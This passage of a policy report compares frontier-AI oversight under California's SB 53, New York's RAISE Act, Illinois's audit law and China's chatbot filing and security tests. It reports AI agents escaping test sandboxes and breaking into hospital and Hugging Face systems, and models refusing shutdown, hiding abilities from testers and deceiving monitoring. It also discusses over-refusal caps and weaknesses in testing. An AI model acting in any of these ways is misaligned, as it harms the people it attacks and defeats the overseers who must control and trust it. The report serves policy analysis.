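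Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter qualifications would probably bring it business and keep out cheaper competitors. Her criticism is still correct, since the two-page text leaves these questions open. Her remedies are ordinary in financial auditing: minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and outside review of the auditors' work. Congress went further in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, and created a board under the SEC to inspect auditors of public companies, but the accord has no equivalent.

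Accreditation would not solve the problem of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lacked features standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks that would remain reliable even if someone tried to deceive the auditor. The task force could ask each signatory to state which level its auditor will reach. This would cost almost nothing, require no new law, and let outsiders tell a thorough audit from a token one.

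Investors may enforce some of this before regulators do. In its September prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned of unpredictable legal claims over its models' behaviour. American securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about important facts. If a listed developer told shareholders that an independent auditor had approved its controls when the auditor had seen only a fraction of them, its shareholders or the SEC could sue. Such lawsuits would protect investors, but not a hospital whose network the developer's model had attacked.

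## California, New York and Illinois: state offices for frontier models

Three states have written into law much of what the White House accord leaves voluntary. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on January 1, 2027. Each law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to a state office. No office in the three states can stop a company from releasing a model.

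Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). A developer could hardly avoid all three, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes their laws as a national standard in practice. The FRONTIER Act would probably override much of what these laws require.

### Who is covered, and what they publish

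SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. As under the FRONTIER Act, a research company with almost no revenue is exempt from these duties even if it spends billions.

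Every covered developer must publish a short report on a new model by release day, listing the model's intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and describe how much outsiders took part in them. Its safety framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the protection of unreleased weights, and risks from models it uses only internally. The developer can redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain why and keep the full text for five years.

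New York requires the same frameworks and reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Illinois law is also very similar in scope, apart from its audits, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The states differ much more in which office receives the information and what that office can do with it.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
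|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Civil penalties, with a separate limit for later violations |
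| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

### California splits the work three ways

The Office of Emergency Services, better known for responding to earthquakes and wildfires, receives the incident reports and must review those from developers. It may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. Large developers must also send it a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. SB 53 gives the office no right to demand developers' logs, visit their premises or test their models.

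By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions that determine who the law covers, but only the legislature can change them. The first report will be important because, according to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the 10^26 threshold. The department has to weigh two conflicting aims, which are to let developers know before training whether the law will cover them and to let outsiders check whether it does. The first aim favours a compute threshold, while the second favours test results because outsiders can only estimate a model's training compute.

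Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, which a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about every ten minutes. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

Whistleblowers can also report to the attorney general, and they may be the state's best source of information because the state cannot inspect developers. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. If one of them shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

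Under SB 53, only the emergency office can make binding rules, and only to designate a federal standard for incident reporting as equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but it breaks state law if it makes that choice and doesn't comply. New York and Illinois have similar provisions, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). California's version covers federal guidance as well as law, so voluntary advice from CAISI could become binding on a developer that opted for it.

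The case for such a light regime is that nobody yet knows which rules would work. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that premature rules could entrench bad policies, while delay could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and collects evidence for later laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

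That is a good argument against writing technical requirements into a statute. It does not justify leaving the emergency office unable to check what companies tell it, and Singer and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. (One member of their writing group now works for the emergency office, and another for Anthropic.)

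### New York puts its office inside a financial regulator

The New York legislature first passed a tougher bill, which would have banned large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments of March 2026 replaced most of the bill with California's approach. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

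New York dropped the ban from its RAISE Act but created an office that can write rules. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers, and its head reports to the DFS superintendent. It can adopt whatever regulations it needs to carry out the Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. It shares enforcement with the attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Large developers must file a statement with the office about who they are and where they operate, or pay $1,000 for each day it is missing. They also share the office's running costs, much as banks and insurers pay for the rest of DFS.

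The office could use its power to specify how detailed a framework must be or what a developer must disclose after an incident, but it probably could not require approval before release. In 2014 New York's highest court struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks because the city's health board had made a policy choice that belonged to elected legislators. A licensing scheme that the legislature never voted for would be open to the same objection, particularly since the legislature removed from the Act a ban on dangerous releases.

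DFS already has much of what a new agency would need years to build, including enforcement lawyers, a steady income from industry, and experience handling urgent reports. Since 2017 it has required financial companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. It also has experience with new technology, having created the first state licence for cryptocurrency businesses in 2015. Several companies, including the exchange Kraken, left New York rather than apply for one.

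Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that financial regulators already have a secure platform that states could use to share confidential reports on frontier models. Sharing them would help California most, since New York will often hear about an incident 12 days before California does.

But DFS, like the SEC, has no particular expertise in frontier models. The superintendent must also handle other emergencies, which would probably delay the review of an AI report. In March 2023, for example, DFS had to close Signature Bank within days of a run on its deposits. The office also does not inherit DFS's strongest powers, such as examining a bank's books and taking over a failing bank, because those powers come from banking law and AI developers do not hold bank charters.

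New York's choice still seems sensible for a state with no AI agency. The state can get technical knowledge from outside experts under contract more easily than it can get legal authority and a working enforcement department. The main risk is that the office stays a small unit that collects filings. A superintendent could easily let that happen because nothing would visibly go wrong until a serious incident.

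### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois is the first state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its obligations, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law also strengthens protection for whistleblowers and stops cities and counties from writing their own AI rules. The framework and audit requirements begin on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect.

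An audit of this kind tests whether a company does what its framework promises, but reveals little about whether those promises are adequate. A developer whose framework promised only one afternoon of testing for each model could pass by doing that much. The FRONTIER Act's assessors would also judge whether the precautions were adequate.

A compliance audit could settle disputes that outsiders can't. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could work independently for long periods. An auditor with access to internal records could establish how OpenAI had interpreted the requirement before the release, and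 could tell the company to fix the wording.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups worried about liability, the lack of standards and the effect on open-source developers, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. The complaint about standards is fair, since auditors have not agreed on how to audit a frontier developer.

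In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that set criteria for designating independent verification organisations and create a registry of AI auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors will be able to carry out certain audits of compliance with California law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was building its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. For now, California does not require frontier developers to hire auditors, whereas Illinois will require it starting a year before California's registry has to open.

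### One incident, four deadlines

In a hypothetical case set in 2028, a large developer's model, trained with more than 10^26 operations, escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital's network. Equipment fails and a patient is injured. The developer finds out at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, March 1.

| Deadline | Who must be told | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, March 2, if someone is still in imminent danger | In California, a suitable authority such as the police | Use its ordinary emergency powers |
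| Saturday, March 4 | New York's office in DFS | Review the report and enforce its share of the Act |
| Saturday, March 4 | Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | The attorney general can sue if the developer broke the law |
| Thursday, March 16 | California's emergency office | Review the report and pass it to other parts of government |

California's incident report can be very short. It must give the date, why the incident qualifies for reporting, a plain description of it, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Neither California's emergency office nor the new offices in other states could order the developer to switch the model off.

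The injury alone would not violate SB 53. The attorney general could seek a penalty if the developer reported late, made misleading statements or ignored its own framework. If it had fully followed a weak framework, it would owe the state nothing, though the patient could still sue under ordinary law. In Illinois, the next audit should at least show whether the developer had the containment measures it promised.

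Under California's SB 53, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the state might never hear about an escape that hurts no one. New York's definition uses the same words. An OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face therefore probably did not qualify on that ground, though it could have qualified if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring in a way that clearly raised catastrophic risk. In California, the theft of a model's weights also counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a developer need not report that a foreign spy agency has copied its best model if no one is hurt.

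These gaps undermine the purpose of collecting evidence, because near misses are the most useful evidence available before a disaster. The FRONTIER Act would require reports of both kinds of event, even if no injury occurs.

### The first year, and California's plans for a shutdown power

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, but the public can see little of how it works. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the emergency office's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect.

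The federal government threatens all three states' laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on the ground that they interfere with trade between states. That argument had already become harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though it mostly affected farmers outside the state. A free speech objection may be stronger. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. Developers could argue that requiring them to make statements about catastrophic risk is similar, though a company's account of how it tests its own product looks much more like an ordinary safety disclosure.

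California may soon go much further. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a broader bill, saying it applied strict standards to large models without considering where people used them. After AI agents attacked governments, banks and companies in 2026, he convened a group of experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced their recommendations on November 18. Under them, the state would set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training as well as before release. It could also cap the use of AI to design its successors and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

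According to Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. A bill will have to specify whether the power also covers a company that is trying to contain its system and failing, which is at least as likely in an emergency. It will also have to name an office with the staff to decide on a shutdown within hours. The emergency office now reviews short reports, which is poor preparation for making that decision.

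On December 1 Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that he would issue an order the following week so agencies could start preparing before any bill passed. He leaves office in January. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, is more likely than Newsom to decide whether to call a special session, in which a law could take effect immediately. Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

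## China's Cyberspace Administration: filing and security assessment before public release

Since August 2023, China has required AI services open to the public to be tested before release, a requirement California is considering for AI models. The Chinese tests mostly check for text and images that the state forbids. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the system. The required "filing" works much like an approval, because a company may not launch a chatbot to the Chinese public until the administration has accepted its filing.

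### One office with two names

The Cyberspace Administration is a government agency that writes rules and punishes companies. It is also a Communist Party office serving the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, whose chair is China's leader, Xi Jinping. In 2014 China's cabinet authorised it to manage online content across the country, and it came to regulate chatbots largely because they produce content.

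Chinese ministries and agencies can make binding rules under laws passed by the legislature. When a subject falls within several bodies' powers, they normally issue the rule together. Seven bodies, including the ministries for public security, education and industry, therefore signed the main rule on chatbots. Its aims, according to the first article in Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, include the healthy development of AI, national security and the public interest.

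The administration published a draft in April 2023 and the final measures in July, which took effect on August 15. Few American agencies could move that quickly. One reason for the difference is that Chinese courts cannot annul a ministry's rule, so the drafters did not have to prepare for a lawsuit.

### From self-assessment to the register

The duty to file applies to services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". In practice this covers almost any chatbot open to the public. A company in Shanghai that wanted to launch one would go through these steps:

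1. It assesses its own training data, model and safety measures against a national standard, or hires someone to do so.
2. It compiles a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and several banks of test questions.
3. It sends these to the Shanghai cyberspace office with its assessment report, user agreement and rules for labelling data.
4. The Shanghai office checks the documents and tests the model, then passes the application to the national administration for a second review.
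5. If both are satisfied, the service enters the national register and gets a number, which the company must display to users.

An app that simply calls a model already on the register needs only local registration. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 apps or functions had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice on the register, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the national figure at 748 at the end of 2025. The administration therefore accepted about 50 services a month in 2026, roughly the number of novel drugs the FDA approves in a year. At that pace, its reviewers can hardly study each model in depth.

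The administration keeps its powers over a service after launch. Under the 2023 measures, inspectors can make a company explain where its training data came from, how it labelled the data and how its algorithms work. They can order corrections, suspend the service in serious cases, and have foreign services blocked. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, officials dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to the July 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, a monthly digest from the law firm 植德律师事务所.

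### What counts as a pass

The current standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but officials use it to judge filings, so a company that ignored it would struggle to get on the register. The table gives its main tests.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
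|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions for human checks and 1,000 for software | 90% acceptable in each |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

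A developer must also avoid any data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The last test in the table is meant to stop cautious developers from making their models refuse all political questions. The model must answer nearly all of the test's questions, which cover topics such as China's political system, beliefs, history and national heroes.

The 90% test is strict in that it applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering. The sample of 1,000 is also large enough to distinguish models just below the threshold from those just above it. A model whose true rate was 88% would pass fewer than one time in 20, and one at 92% would nearly always pass.

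The weakness is that the pass mark is an average across all risks. The question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of the most important risks. A model that failed all 50 questions on one of those risks could still get 97.5% of a 2,000-question bank right. That may be tolerable for insults about someone's occupation, but it would be a very poor way to test whether a model helps with a pathogen.

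Companies also write their own question banks, and the standard suggests using them to improve the model and then testing it again. A good score may therefore show only that the model has learned the questions. Monthly updates to the bank help a little, but a real check requires officials to ask questions that the company has not seen.

### Content, data and the missing dangers

The questions cover 31 types of risk. Eight concern "socialist core values", a heading that includes both pornography and inciting people to overthrow the state. Nine concern discrimination. Twelve are commercial wrongs, such as stealing trade secrets, or violations of personal rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

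None of the 31 types mentions weapons or hacking. An answer containing a recipe for nerve gas would presumably still fail, as illegal content or a danger to health, so developers have some reason to train their models to refuse such requests. But the test does not measure what a model can do, so a model as good at breaking into networks as GPT-6.2 Astra could pass by answering 1,000 questions acceptably.

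Chinese officials know about these dangers. The standard's predecessor, a 2024 technical document reproduced in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, told developers to watch for the risk that models might deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the passage.

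Such warnings now appear mainly in a separate safety governance framework, which a national standards committee writes under the administration's guidance. The first version, in 2024, said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The 2025 version added a principle of "preventing loss of control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A commentary on the administration's website linked this principle to human survival.

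TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, reports that some models have already refused to shut down, hidden their abilities from testers, or broken out of a test environment into real systems. It warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic risks.

The framework is only guidance. In an interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Regulators would still need tests to check companies against it. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the administration's technical centre, conceded that China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to assess how well safeguards hold, according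 to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

The other recent measures do not close the gap:

- The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring and supervision of AI risks, but gives developers no specific test to pass. It also raised the maximum fine for the worst breaches to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which is small beside the EU's 3% of worldwide turnover.
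- Joint guidelines of May 2026 tell developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and say that users should keep the final decision.
- A state-led benchmark that officials began building in July deals with problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, according to Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

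As of early December 2026, China apparently still had no binding rule requiring developers to test models for dangerous cyber or biological abilities before release.

### Models that never reach the register

The 2023 measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally indefinitely without filing anything. If an agent escaped during a test, as the framework describes, the filing requirement would not yet apply, though the police could investigate the break-in afterwards. The EU's research exemption leaves a similar gap.

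The standard does not clearly cover openly released weights. It defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interface "etc.", which may not include posting a file for download. A Chinese developer must file its own chatbot, and so must anyone else in China who builds a public service on the weights, unless a local registration is enough. But the developer can apparently publish the weights, including to users abroad, without a review.

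Framework 3.0 acknowledges that a developer cannot protect or repair every copy of an open model. For models that run on a phone, the standard requires the manufacturer to activate the service through official channels, keep safety logs and send out updated keyword lists, but these measures don't work for a file that anyone can copy.

Chinese developers defend open weights partly on security grounds. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round a British test sandbox in August, and the Chinese question banks don't test for that kind of behaviour.

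### How filing differs from drug approval

Chinese chatbots and American drugs both need a regulator's agreement before they reach the public, but drug companies have much better protection against a bad decision, and the public learns much more about an approval when the product is a drug.

The Chinese register gives the service's name, the company, the filing number and little else, so users cannot find out whether a chatbot scored 90% or 99% in its security assessment, or on which subjects it failed. The FDA, by contrast, publishes its reviewers' analysis of the drugs it approves, including how they performed in trials.

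The word "filing" also affects a company's rights. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, an agency must normally decide on a licence within 20 working days, give reasons for a refusal and tell the applicant how to challenge it. The same law bars ministries from creating new licences by rule. Calling the procedure a filing avoids that ban but leaves applicants without a clear claim to the deadline or the reasons. An employee of a Hangzhou AI company told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the whole process took months. The company could in principle have asked for an official review or sued, but few companies would want to sue the office that polices all their online content.

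Like the Cyberspace Administration, the FDA is not independent of its country's leader, because the US President can dismiss the agency's head at any time. But the FDA has to apply a test that Congress wrote, and a company can ask a court outside the President's control to check whether the agency did so. The Cyberspace Administration helps write the rules, runs the reviews and answers to a Communist Party commission.

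Filing also requires less of a company after launch. When a developer makes an important update to its model, the standard requires the developer's own staff to assess it again. They can keep pace with weekly releases far better than the FDA could, but this system relies on the developer to notice when a model has become dangerous.

### Two accounts of the system's purpose

Chinese officials present the system as a way to make AI both useful and safe. Xi said in July that AI should "always remain under human control". Wen rejects the idea that safety holds back innovation, arguing that precautions should be proportionate to the risk and that something that does great damage hardly counts as innovation. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers in Beijing mostly regard AI as powerful but governable.

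Zou and Zhang describe the 2023 measures more narrowly, as aimed at the risks of public-facing services, especially unsafe content. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, thinks the standards reflect the leadership's fear of content the party finds objectionable. It doubts that companies racing to release models will fully follow the standards, and criticises the standards committee for becoming less transparent.

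The tests support the critics' view of the system's purpose, since political content comes first on the list of risks and weapons do not appear. Enforcement is harder to judge from outside because, although many companies have filed, nobody has published the test results that would show how carefully they follow the standard. Companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu helped draft the standard, which should make it practical but gave them a chance to keep it easy to meet.

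Officials in every Chinese province routinely test models before the public can use them, and no Western government has a similar system. Officials could add questions about weapons by revising the standard, without a new law. Testing for cyber abilities or loss of control would be much harder, because it would need simulated networks and skilled testers instead of longer question banks. These tests would also do nothing about American models, which China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, called a serious risk to the country's critical infrastructure in September.

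A general AI law could turn filing into a proper licence, with deadlines and written reasons, and extend the requirement to models that companies use only internally. China's planning agency said in July that it would speed up work on such a law.
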